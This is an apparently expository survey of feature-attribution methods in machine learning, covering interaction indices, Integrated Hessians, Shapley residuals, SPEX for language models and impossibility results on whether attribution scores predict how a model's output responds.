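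For image classifiers, the method avoids the problem with pixels by using channels as features. A channel is a map of where the network has detected some pattern, and its average strength provides a natural scale. The method combines the channels into a heat map, which is tested by masking the highest-scoring regions and measuring how much the label's probability falls. Across 24 combinations of network and dataset, the heat maps scored an average of 0.011 lower than those from Grad-CAM, a standard method that weights the channels by their slopes. The gap is small, since most scores were around 0.6. Calibration took less than a second for one network but a median of 25 minutes for another.

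### Turning curves back into scores

The heat maps use only one value from each channel's function, the contribution at that channel's strength in the image, and replace negative values with zero. They show which regions support the label but leave out whether a channel has saturated and what would happen if it were stronger, even though the method has already recovered that information.

Gkolemis and colleagues also reduce curves to scores so that readers know which plots to look at first. They define a feature's importance as the spread of its averaged curve, which was 122 rentals for the hour. This correctly ranks the hour first, but the score omits the times of the peaks. If spread means the standard deviation and x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the functions min(x, 1) and max(x − 1, 0) both have an importance of 0.32, although the first rises only below x = 1 and the second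 only above it.

Any cancellation in the averaged curve also affects the importance score. If x is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in the example function, and z is equally often 1 and −1, the averaged curve is flat and the importance of x is 0, although x affects the output for every input. Gkolemis and colleagues reduce this risk by also reporting H, which measures how much the individual curves differ from the average. In the example, H is 0.29, so the reader would know to look at the individual curves. For the hour in the bike-rental model, H was 96 rentals, almost as large as the importance.

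Someone who wants only a ranking may gain little by calculating curves first. Caicedo and colleagues converted NObSP's functions into contribution scores by subtracting each function's value at the baseline, and ranked the features of nine tabular datasets by average absolute score. They compared these rankings, and those from Integrated Gradients, with how much the prediction changed when they reset each feature to the baseline. The Integrated Gradients rankings matched these changes better on eight datasets and tied on the ninth. Caicedo and colleagues had expected this, since Integrated Gradients is designed to explain a change from a baseline.

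## The case for reporting interactions between features

A response curve leaves out what happens when two features change together. A doctor who prescribes two drugs at once needs to know their combined effect, which may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

Two functions are enough to prove that single-feature curves can't fill this gap:

f(x, z) = min(x, 1) + xz

g(x, z) = min(x, 1) + x + 2z − 2

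If z stays at 1, both functions equal min(x, 1) + x. If x stays at 2, both equal 1 + 2z. Their response curves through the input (2, 1) are therefore identical, for x and for z, but their outputs differ when both features are zero:

| Input | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −2 |

Setting x to zero lowers either output by 3, and setting z to zero lowers it by 2. In g these falls add up, so setting both to zero lowers the output by 5. In f the output falls by only 3, because removing either feature already removes the whole product xz, which is worth 2 and can't disappear twice. The joint effect measures the discrepancy:

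f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2

The same calculation gives 0 for g. Curves for inputs with other values of z would show the difference, but comparing them already means studying two features together.

The Shapley value does distinguish f from g, because it uses the output at the baseline (0, 0). It can't distinguish f from a third function, h(x, z) = min(x, 1) + x/2 + z. In f, x alone adds 1 to the baseline output, z alone adds nothing, and their interaction adds another 2. The Shapley value splits that 2 equally, so x gets 2 and z gets 1. In h, x alone adds 2 and z alone adds 1, so the scores are the same, although the features don't interact. Yet setting x to zero lowers f by 3 and h by 2. Integrated Gradients also gives the same scores for both functions.

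### More subsets than scores

Ideally, the scores of any group of features would add up to the effect of removing that group. This is impossible for f at (2, 1), because the score for x would have to be 3 and the score for z would have to be 2, but their sum would also have to be 3.

Ancona and colleagues use the same contradiction to prove the result described earlier, that their five methods all predict the effect of removing any group of features only if the model behaves linearly. They explain that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom. A model with d features has 2ᵈ − 1 groups that an analyst could remove. With 20 features, 20 scores would have to predict 1,048,575 changes in the output, which is possible only if the change from removing each group equals the sum of the changes from removing its features individually.

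Curvature without interactions makes only some attribution methods inaccurate. For the function x² + z² with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives scores of x² and z². These match the drop in output when either feature is set to zero, and their sum matches the drop when both are. Gradient times input gives 2x² and 2z², which are twice the actual drops.

Ancona and colleagues also measured how badly the scores fail in practice. For each input, they removed 100 random groups of features of a given size and correlated the changes in output with the sums of the removed features' scores. Scores from removing one feature at a time were, by definition, perfect for single features, but they got steadily worse as the groups grew. Integrated Gradients did better for large groups. In a shallow network that classified movie reviews, all the methods predicted the effects of removals almost perfectly,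 which suggests that each word contributed nearly independently of the others.

### Main effects and joint effects

The functional ANOVA decomposition (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance) separates what each feature does alone from what features do together. For two features it is

f(x, z) = m + a(x) + b(z) + c(x, z)

Here m is the average output over the data. The main effect a(x) is the average output at that value of x, minus m, and b(z) is the same for z. The joint effect c(x, z) is whatever remains. With more features, the decomposition includes a term for every pair, every triple and so on.

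Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and z is equally often 1 and −1. For f = min(x, 1) + xz, the terms are

- m = 0.75
- a(x) = min(x, 1) − 0.75
- b(z) = z
- c(x, z) = (x − 1)z

The main effect of x is the averaged curve from the previous section, shifted down by 0.75. The product, which cancelled out of that curve, reappears in b and c. Because the features are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the output variance of 1.44. The joint effect accounts for 0.33 of that, or 23%. If the features were correlated, the terms would be too, and their variances would no longer add up to the total.

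Joint effects depend on the reference, just as contribution scores do. At (2, 1), the joint effect c is 1 rather than the 2 calculated earlier, because it is measured against the average over the data. If the only data point is the baseline (0, 0), the terms at (2, 1) are 0, 1, 0 and 2, so the joint effect is 2 again.

### Interaction indices

The joint effect c is a function of two features, so showing all of it takes a surface or a heat map. An interaction index reduces it to one number for one prediction. Grabisch and Roubens proposed the Shapley interaction index in 1999:

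I(i, j) = Σ over groups S without i and j of w(S) · [v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)]

Here v is defined as in the Shapley value formula. The bracket is the joint effect of i and j when the features in S are present. The weights w(S) = |S|!(d − |S| − 2)!/(d − 1)! add up to 1, so the index is a weighted average of these joint effects. With two features, S can only be empty, so the index is 2 for f and 0 for h.

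Averaging can also hide an interaction among three features when only pairs are scored. For the product xyz at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, any two features have a joint effect of 0 if the third is absent and 1 if it is present, so each pair gets an average score of 0.5. These scores don't show that the output is zero unless all three features are present. They also add up to 1.5, although the output is 1.

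The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a generalisation of the Shapley value to groups, produces scores that add up to the total. If the analyst stops at pairs, each feature's score is its effect on its own, and the pairs share the rest. The three pairs in xyz then get ⅓ each. For f at (2, 1), x gets 1, z gets 0 and the pair gets 2, a breakdown that the Shapley value does not show. *TT-FSI* (2026) explains that *Faith-Shap* instead uses the scores that best approximate the outputs for all groups of features, using Shapley weights.

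Like a single score, these indices do not show how the output would change if a feature moved beyond its actual value. The function min(x, 1) + min(x, 2) · z has the same outputs as f at all four combinations of baseline and actual values, so every index gives both functions the same scores at (2, 1). But raising x above 2 increases f and leaves the new function unchanged.

### Integrated Hessians

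Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend Integrated Gradients to pairs. The score for feature i is itself a function of all the features, so they apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to find how much feature j contributed to that score. They call the result Integrated Hessians, after the matrix of second derivatives:

Γᵢⱼ = (uᵢ − u′ᵢ)(uⱼ − u′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂uᵢ∂uⱼ (u′ + αβ(u − u′)) dα dβ

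In the example function f, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. The features differ from the baseline (0, 0) by 2 and 1, and the integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ for x and z is 2 × 1 × ¼ × 1 = 0.5. Γ for z and x is also 0.5, so the pair's total interaction is 1. Subtracting 0.5 from each feature's Integrated Gradients score leaves main effects of 1.5 for x and 0.5 for z. The two interaction terms and two main effects add up to 3, the change in output.

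The Shapley interaction index gave this pair a score of 2. Integrated Hessians counts half of the product as main effects, so z gets a main effect of 0.5 even though changing z alone from the baseline doesn't change the output. Two correct methods can therefore give different interaction scores for the same features, so their scores shouldn't be compared directly.

Janizek and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes exclusive or, whose output is high if exactly one of two features is on. With both off as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 0 when both are on, the same as when both are off. The function x + z − 2xz also computes exclusive or and makes the calculation easy. At (1, 1), the method gives each feature a main effect of 0.5 and an interaction of −0.5 with the other feature, which add up to 0. In the actual network, the output has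 saturated at this input, so the second derivatives there are zero and would not show the interaction. The method avoids this problem by integrating from the baseline.

Like Najafi and colleagues, Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with Softplus in ReLU networks. Their method scales well because a graphics processor can compute many second derivatives in parallel. By comparison, for a network with 500 features and 1,000 inputs, even a rough estimate of the Shapley interaction index from 200 samples would have taken about 1,000 hours.

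One application of Integrated Hessians is to a model of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, trained on 12,362 measurements. The presence of Venetoclax was the most important feature, but its contribution varied a lot between samples. Integrated Hessians traced part of this variation to a strong negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, and other data confirmed that the two drugs work less well together than their individual effects suggest. A doctor choosing a combination would need to know about this interaction, which Venetoclax's contribution score doesn't include.

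### Shapley residuals

An analyst may want only a warning that a score leaves something out. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, calculate one from the changes that the Shapley value averages. If feature i doesn't interact with the others, switching it to its actual value changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are. Their method works as follows:

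1. List the change in output for every possible switch of feature i. For switches of other features, write 0.
2. Find the set of outputs vᵢ, one for each group of features, whose changes match this list as closely as possible in the least-squares sense.
3. Subtract the changes in vᵢ from the list. What remains is the Shapley residual of feature i.

A feature's Shapley value is vᵢ with all features present minus vᵢ with none. The residual is zero exactly when the feature doesn't interact with others.

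In the example f, switching x adds 1 if z is absent and 3 if it is present. The closest fit has a total of 2, which is the Shapley value, and misses each of the four entries by 0.5, so the residual has length 1. For h the residual is 0, so it distinguishes the two functions even though their scores are identical.

Kumar and colleagues use a similar pair of models, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent features that average zero. At (1, 1, 1), every feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both models, but raising x₂ by 1 adds 1 to the first output and 2 to the second. In the second model, x₂ and x₃ each have a non-zero residual, but the residual for the set {x₂, x₃} is zero, so they interact only with each other.

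They also trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office is occupied, using the light level and the hour. For one observation, a light level of 320 raised the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known to be 10. The Shapley value for light is the average of these, −0.04. An analyst who saw only that number might conclude that light hardly mattered, but the large residual would be a reason to doubt that conclusion.

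The exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of features, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features. A large residual for one feature also doesn't show which other features it interacts with, unless the analyst calculates residuals for sets of features as well. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether people make better decisions with the warning.

### Interactions in language models

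Words in a text depend on each other much more than the columns of a typical table do. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, but the positive meaning comes from their combination, and hiding "never" makes the sentence negative.

SPEX hides parts of an input, such as words or sentences, and records how the model's output changes. For a classifier the output is the score for a label, and for a generated answer it is the log-probability of the original answer. SPEX then approximates the output as a sum of Fourier terms:

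v(S) = Σ over groups T of ± F(T)

The sign is positive if an even number of the features in T are visible and negative otherwise. If each feature is visible at random half the time, these are the terms of the functional ANOVA decomposition, so the variance of the output is the sum of F(T)² over all non-empty groups. In the example f, the outputs for the four combinations are 0, 1, 0 and 3. F is −1 for x, −0.5 for z and 0.5 for the pair, so the interaction accounts for a sixth of the variance. An additive score can therefore explain at most five sixths of the variance, an R² of 0.83.

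A text with n words has 2ⁿ terms, one for each group of words, which is far too many to calculate. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and chooses which words to hide using an error-correcting code, which engineers designed to recover messages from noisy channels. Each batch of outputs gives sums of many terms. If one large term dominates a sum, SPEX identifies its group from how the term's sign changes when different words are hidden. SPEX then subtracts that term and looks for the next one.

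Kang and colleagues tested the method on movie reviews with DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting. For each input, they hid 10,000 new random selections of features and measured how well each explanation predicted the model's outputs. The table gives the average R². The additive column shows the better result from LIME and the Banzhaf value, which both fit a linear model to the outputs.

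| Dataset | Features | SPEX | Additive | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Movie reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Movie reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |

The additive column is a fairer comparison than SHAP's very poor results, because Shapley values only have to add up to the output gap, and nothing in their definition makes them good at predicting outputs for random selections. The additive results suggest that interactions account for about a sixth of the variance in the shortest reviews and more than half in the shortest HotpotQA inputs, which makes sense for questions that depend on several sentences. SPEX is better in every row, though its advantage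 is modest for the longest inputs.

In one case study, GPT-4o mini answered a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, and it was wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original problem. This hypothesis is plausible, and it would have been hard to reach from the SHAP scores alone. Changing the wording further could test it.

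### Whether there are too many interactions

A model with 1,000 features has 499,500 possible pairwise interactions and about 166 million possible three-way interactions. If many of them mattered, nobody could compute or read them all. Advocates of interaction scores answer that only a few are large.

SPEX used an average of about 82 terms for the longest movie reviews, a negligible fraction of those possible. This is weaker evidence of sparsity than it seems, because SPEX used about 370 terms, or 37% of those possible, for reviews of 8 to 15 words, where it predicted the output almost perfectly. Reviews a hundred times as long are unlikely to contain fewer interactions. SPEX probably failed to find many of them, and the 29% of variance it left unexplained in the longest reviews may be partly due to many small interactions.

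*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports the more limited claim that a small fraction of interactions in language models are large and most are close to zero. For large models it recommends approximations such as the sparse Möbius transform, which looks for groups of features that have an effect only when all their members are present. Kang and colleagues report that this algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies noise.

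*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) ran SPEX on 20 inputs from each of two tasks until its R² was above 0.9. When a group of features had one of the largest terms, the terms for the groups formed by removing one feature were also among the largest more than 80% of the time. Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning this structure because each tree adds features one split at a time. ProxySPEX therefore trains such trees to predict the language model's outputs, calculates the trees' Fourier terms exactly, and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

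On four datasets with inputs of 60 to 512 features, ProxySPEX predicted model outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. It needed roughly a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for the same accuracy. With fewer runs, SPEX often did worse than LASSO, so an additive explanation can be better when there isn't enough data to estimate interactions. ProxySPEX still takes a lot of computation, since the largest budget in these tests comes to about 37,000 runs for a text of 512 words.

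The trees can also miss an interaction when smaller subsets of its features have no effects of their own. In the extreme case, exclusive or, the Fourier terms for the single features are zero and only the pair's term remains, so neither feature looks useful for a first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly on such functions.

They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions about US history. They set groups of heads to zero, estimated the interactions between heads, and used these estimates to choose which heads to remove. The pruned models answered new questions more accurately than models pruned with LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions between heads in the same layer were much stronger in the later layers, so single-head scores would be a poor guide to removing several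 heads there.

Even a short list of interactions is difficult to read. Both papers acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single scores and need better visualisations. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, SPEX's top three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the human annotations are a flat list, so they can confirm that SPEX found the right sentences but not that it found the right logical relationship between them.

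With only a few features, an analyst can test every combination and so avoid both estimation and long lists. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five components of the instructions for a language-model agent. It finds 183 cases in which a component helped more when others were already present than when they were absent, so choosing components one at a time by their individual benefit is unreliable.

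## Whether a score tells you how the output will respond

People often use attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. A loan applicant whose income has a score of −0.2 may conclude that a higher income would help, and an analyst may ignore a feature whose score is close to zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer drug trials in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measured benefit.

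All four response curves gave x a contribution score of 1, but at x = 2 one is flat, one is falling and two are rising at different rates, so it seems risky to predict the output's response from the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every method with complete and linear scores has this problem, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Unless the analyst knows more about the model, no way of interpreting the scores is sure to beat random guessing.

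### The question as a hypothesis test

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the output rises or falls as x moves within a distance δ of its actual value. The analyst sees only the scores and applies some rule to choose between the two answers. The rule may involve chance. Two numbers measure how good it is:

- Specificity is the probability of answering "rises" when the output rises.
- Sensitivity is the probability of answering "falls" when the output falls.

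Both are worst cases over all the models the analyst considers possible. A coin flip gets 0.5 for each, and always answering "falls" gets 0 and 1. For any rule that ignores the scores, the two add up to 1, so the scores are useful only if some rule that uses them has a higher total.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, x can vary continuously near its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the interval in question, as a black image or a training dataset normally does. Second, whatever the output does inside the interval, the set of possible models includes ones that continue it outside with straight pieces of any slope. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

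Under these assumptions, specificity and sensitivity sum to at most 1 for every complete and linear method and every rule. Linearity here only requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is the same as if its own function were the whole model.

### Bending the function elsewhere

The proof keeps the function fixed near the input and changes it further away to give the score any desired value. For example, suppose a model has one feature, with an input of x = 2, a baseline of 0, and an interval around the input from 1.5 to 2.5. By completeness, the score must equal f(2) − f(0).

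Inside the interval, one model is 3 − x, which falls as x increases, and the other is x − 1, which rises. Both equal 1 at x = 2. Below x = 1.5, each model continues as a straight line, and we can choose the line's slope to set f(0) and therefore the score.

| Score for x | Output at 0 | Slope below 1.5, falling model | Slope below 1.5, rising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 6 | −3 | −3.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
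| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −9 | 7 | 6.33 |

Each row contains a falling model and a rising model with the same score. A rule that depends only on the score predicts "falls" with the same probability p for both. It is right with probability p for the falling model and 1 − p for the rising one, so its average accuracy across the two is 1/2. Each column contains models that behave identically near the input but have very different scores.

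Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't remove the problem. In the row with a score of 1, neither model has a slope larger than 1 anywhere.

### What the slope can do

Bilodeau and colleagues also compare contribution scores with the slope on the easier question of whether a small change in x noticeably changes the output. The two hypotheses are that the output changes by at most δε/2 within distance δ of x, or that it changes by more than δε. They show that the slope always gives the right answer if δ is small enough, but contribution scores can fail however small δ is, because they also depend on the output at the baseline.

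The published statement of this result uses a single δ for a whole set of models, but the proof chooses δ separately for each model. No single δ works for all differentiable models. For example, the function c(x − 2)² has a slope of 0 at x = 2 for every c, but a large enough c makes its output change by any given amount within any given distance. If the curvature never exceeds K, the Taylor bound from earlier gives a safe distance of ε/(2K). The slope's advantage therefore depends on knowing something about the curvature, which the slope doesn't measure.

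Knowing K can also make a contribution score more informative. For a model with one feature at distance D from its baseline, the score divided by the signed distance differs from the slope by at most ½KD. In the example above, D is 2 and the slopes at the input are 1 and −1, so if K were below 1, the sign of the score would reveal the direction of the response. The bound doesn't apply to the models in the table because they have sharp kinks. The slope is still better for small changes, since its error grows with the size of the change, while the contribution score's error grows with the distance to the baseline.

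### Errors in a simple family of models

A worst case over a rich set of models might be too pessimistic, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average over a simple set. They took the functions axⁿ − x for a fixed power n of at least 2, drew a from a standard normal distribution, and calculated how often the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope.

The slope is na − 1. If the baseline values of x average zero, and m is the average of their nth powers, the score is a(1 − m) − 1. The slope and score have opposite signs when a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). For example, with n = 2, a = 1 and m = 0.6, the slope is 1 but the score is −0.6. For m between ½ and 1, Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the sign is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time, and their proof gives a minimum of about 29%.

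The proof leaves out the baseline's average, so these figures hold only if that average is zero. If the baseline is 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, and n = 2, the sign is wrong about 15% of the time. That error rate is still high for such simple functions, but it depends on the baseline more than the published range suggests.

### Tests on trained networks

Training might produce networks that avoid the awkward shapes in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues used five standard tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained the outputs for 20 test examples.

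They found the true answers by measuring response curves. For each feature, they ran the network at 20 evenly spaced values within 10% of the feature's range on either side of its actual value, with the other features fixed. They then set two tasks:

- Recourse means finding which way to move a feature to raise the output. The correct answer is "up" if the average output over the higher values exceeds the average over the lower ones. The rule predicts "up" if the score is above a threshold.
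- Spurious-feature detection means finding out whether the output depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A feature counts as influential if the output varies more along its curve than along 80% of the curves from a comparison sample. The rule predicts this if the absolute score is above a threshold.

They tried 40 thresholds for each task and plotted how often the rule was right when the answer was yes against how often it was wrong when the answer was no. Besides the methods already described, they tested SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes at randomly perturbed copies of the input. These findings are from 2022 and come from small networks.

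| Method | Tabular data | Image data |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Close to guessing in almost every test | Close to guessing |
| Integrated Gradients | Close to guessing in most tests, generally worse with the mean as baseline than with the minimum | Close to guessing |
| Slope, SmoothGrad, LIME | Much better than guessing in some tests, no better in others | Close to guessing |

The recourse results have a simpler explanation than curvature. In a linear model f = wx with the mean μ of x as the baseline, the contribution score is w(x − μ). When x is below its mean, the score and the slope w have opposite signs. If x falls above and below its mean equally often, the score has the same sign as the slope only half the time, even though the model is linear. SHAP has the same problem when its baseline is the training data.

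Dividing the score by the distance from the baseline would recover w. With the minimum as baseline, the distance is never negative, which may be why that version of Integrated Gradients did better. So the experiment is good evidence against using the sign of a contribution score to decide which way to change a feature, but weaker evidence that the scores lack the necessary information. The theorem is stronger on this point because it covers every rule, including those that use the distance.

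The poor results for slopes on images are also surprising. Changing one pixel by up to a tenth of its range is a small step for a network that takes hundreds or thousands of pixels as input, so the slope should usually have the right sign. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that image models are more complicated than tabular ones. They also mention that rounding sometimes left the output unchanged when the steps were smaller, and rounding may have affected some of the image results too.

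### Running the model again

The remedy they propose is to define the question precisely and then run the model at enough points to answer it. To check for a spurious feature, an analyst can try random values within the chosen range and see whether the output moves. Suppose the model's slope is never larger than L and the output changes by at least ε somewhere within a range of length δ. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the probability of detecting the change with n runs is

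1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a change in output of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of landing where the output has changed, and five runs detect the change more than 90% of the time. The formula assumes that the affected values lie well inside the range. If they are at its edge, the chance per run is 20%, and the analyst needs 11 runs to exceed the same 90% detection rate.

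The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the chance that a run detects the effect is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, so a 90% chance of detection takes about 22,000 runs. If the affected region is in a corner, it takes about a thousand times as many. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no strategy can avoid exponential growth without more knowledge of the model. These figures apply to a search over all combinations of changes. One more run with the watermark removed is enough to show whether the prediction would change without it.

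### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that a rule will usually fail. A rule that worked for all but one possible model would still fail the worst-case test. The set of possible models is also much larger than the set that training is likely to produce. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this, and offer the polynomials and the experiments as evidence that the failures aren't confined to contrived cases.

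Defenders of contribution scores can also object to the choice of task. Its correct answers come from the response curve, so a method that measures the curve succeeds by construction. A contribution score instead describes how the output came to differ from a baseline output, and the theorem does not show that this description is wrong.

This defence is sound, but it does not support how Liu and colleagues used the scores. It also leaves little reason to calculate contribution scores when the question is about a response. For tabular data, SHAP combined 500 sampled sets of features with 100 baseline examples, which required 50,000 model outputs for each input. The response curves that gave the correct answers needed 20 outputs per feature, or about 200 for a dataset with ten features.

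### How simple a model has to be

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine how much an explanation's informativeness depends on the set of possible models. They start with all models that give the observed prediction, then keep only those whose explanation also matches the observed one. They call an explanation informative if matching it can rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of inputs. This requirement is weak, since ruling out a pattern in a tiny region around the input is enough.

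Slopes tell you how the output will respond if the function is linear, but not if it is linear with added wiggles, however small. A wiggle too small to affect predictions noticeably can still have any slope at the input. Slopes are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even with a limit on steepness. They become informative if both the steepness and the rate at which the slope changes have known limits.

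SHAP scores are informative for decision trees with a known maximum depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. They are also uninformative for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, even though these models have no interactions between features. In such a model, a feature's SHAP score is the height of that feature's own curve at the input, minus the curve's average. But a deep enough tree can have that height on an arbitrarily narrow interval and take any values outside it.

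These results show that slopes, like contribution scores, are informative only if the model's complexity is limited. Günther and colleagues recommend reporting information about that complexity with the explanation, such as how stable the slope is around the input. Their positive results don't show that a score is good enough to act on, because they count an explanation as informative even if it rules out only a few unlikely patterns. The analyst may still be unable to tell whether the output will rise.

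### Giving up completeness or linearity

The theorem applies only to scores that are both complete and linear, so another response is to drop one of these properties. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and drop completeness. They first assign scores to functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build other models as sums of these functions. With one natural choice of starting scores, a feature's score is the value of its partial dependence curve at the input, with all values of the other features weighted equally.

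For a model with one feature, that height is the output. All four response curves equal 1 at x = 2, so this score can't distinguish them either. A score that doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions can therefore still fail to predict how the output will respond.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, drop both properties and learn the scores by training. Their method ranks the internal components of a language model by how much they help to preserve its behaviour on a task. It uses pairs of prompts, one original and one altered, and repeats these steps:

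1. Choose at random how many components to keep, k.
2. Convert the current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher weights for higher scores.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, replacing each component's output with a mixture of its normal value and its value on the altered prompt. The weight is the share of the normal value.
4. Measure how well the model keeps its original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to improve this.

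Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the total of the scores is arbitrary and completeness fails. Linearity fails because the scores have meaning only in comparison with each other. If there were just one component, its weight would always equal k and its score would never change. The more important difference, according to Arora and colleagues, is that the method directly optimises the task the analyst has chosen, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended.

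The method is still partly related to older ones. If the scores start equal and are trained with ordinary gradient descent, the first step produces, on average, a version of Integrated Gradients that gives most weight to the middle of the path. Further training then changes the scores.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well a method finds the parts of a language model responsible for a task, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the others with their values on an altered prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the original answer remains. This measure can rise far above 1 because keeping only some components may strengthen the preference. Arora and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which counts how often the model still prefers the original answer and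 gives more weight to small sets of components. On this measure, the standard version of their method beat Integrated Gradients for some types of component and was close behind it for others.

These results are strong evidence that learning the scores is worthwhile for finding a small set of components that preserves a behaviour. They don't show how the output would change if one component became stronger or weaker, because the method produces one number per component for a whole dataset. A single ranking can also fail to give the best set when components interact. Suppose A adds 1 to the output on its own, while B and C add 3 together but nothing separately. The best single component is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking gives the best choice for both sizes.

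### Steering an El Niño model

Contribution scores can mislead when the question is about a pattern of changes across many features. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) shows this with the model f = x₁ − x₂. At (1, −1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both features have an Integrated Gradients score of 1, which correctly divides the output of 2 between them. But if someone treats the scores as a direction and raises both features equally, the output doesn't change. The slopes, 1 and −1, correctly show that raising x₁ and lowering x₂ increases the output.

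This is the same sign problem as in the recourse experiment. The second feature is below its baseline, so its score is positive even though raising it lowers the output.

Hui and colleagues propose a direction that combines slopes from the whole dataset. For each training input, they multiply the list of slopes by itself to form a matrix of all pairwise products. The average of these matrices, M, records which combinations of features the model responds to strongly. If u is the input and μ the average input, the explanation is the direction of

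M^(1/2) · (u − μ)

Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling out. The off-diagonal entries still show that two features have opposite effects, so the method gives the correct direction, (1, −1), in the linear example.

They tested the method on networks that forecast temperatures in the eastern tropical Pacific from 2,162 inputs, such as sea surface temperatures and ocean currents. The data came from 12,000 simulated years of the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified physical model of the region. For one extreme El Niño, they took a step from the average state along each method's direction and measured how well it reproduced the network's forecast. The step's length was the event's departure from average, projected onto that direction, and a score of 1 meant an exact match. For a convolutional network forecasting ten months ahead, the new method scored 0.83, the slope 0.20,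 Integrated Gradients 0.035 and a gradient-based version of SHAP 0.0015. For very small steps, the slope was necessarily best.

Hui and colleagues then tested the directions on the physical model. Starting from ten ordinary states, they nudged the ocean over three months until it matched the extreme event along the chosen direction, then let the model run for ten more months. With their method, nine of the ten runs ended between 4.33°C and 4.59°C above normal, close to the original event's 4.45°C, and the tenth reached 3.16°C. Every completed run with their method or the slope moved the temperature in the intended direction, for both El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña, while the two contribution methods were less consistent.

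This is a demanding test, because the directions came from a neural network and the effects appeared in a physical simulation. But the average ocean pattern before the strongest 10% of events, which requires no attribution method, also moved every run the right way, though it produced less warming on average. It may also have helped that Hui and colleagues chose nudges that combine changes in ways common in the simulation.

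The response also levelled off. When Hui and colleagues pushed the extreme El Niño state 10% to 30% further along its own direction, the event became little or no stronger, while large enough reductions weakened and eventually reversed it. The direction alone didn't reveal this asymmetry. They found it by trying 13 strengths besides the original, in effect measuring a response curve along the direction.

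### Evidence that would settle it

An analyst can measure how often scores correctly predict a particular trained model's responses by running the model. The analyst would choose inputs and features at random, use each score to predict the effect of a specified change in the feature, and compare the prediction with the actual change in output. If 300 independent checks produced no errors in direction, the analyst could be 95% confident that the error rate for similar cases was below 1%.

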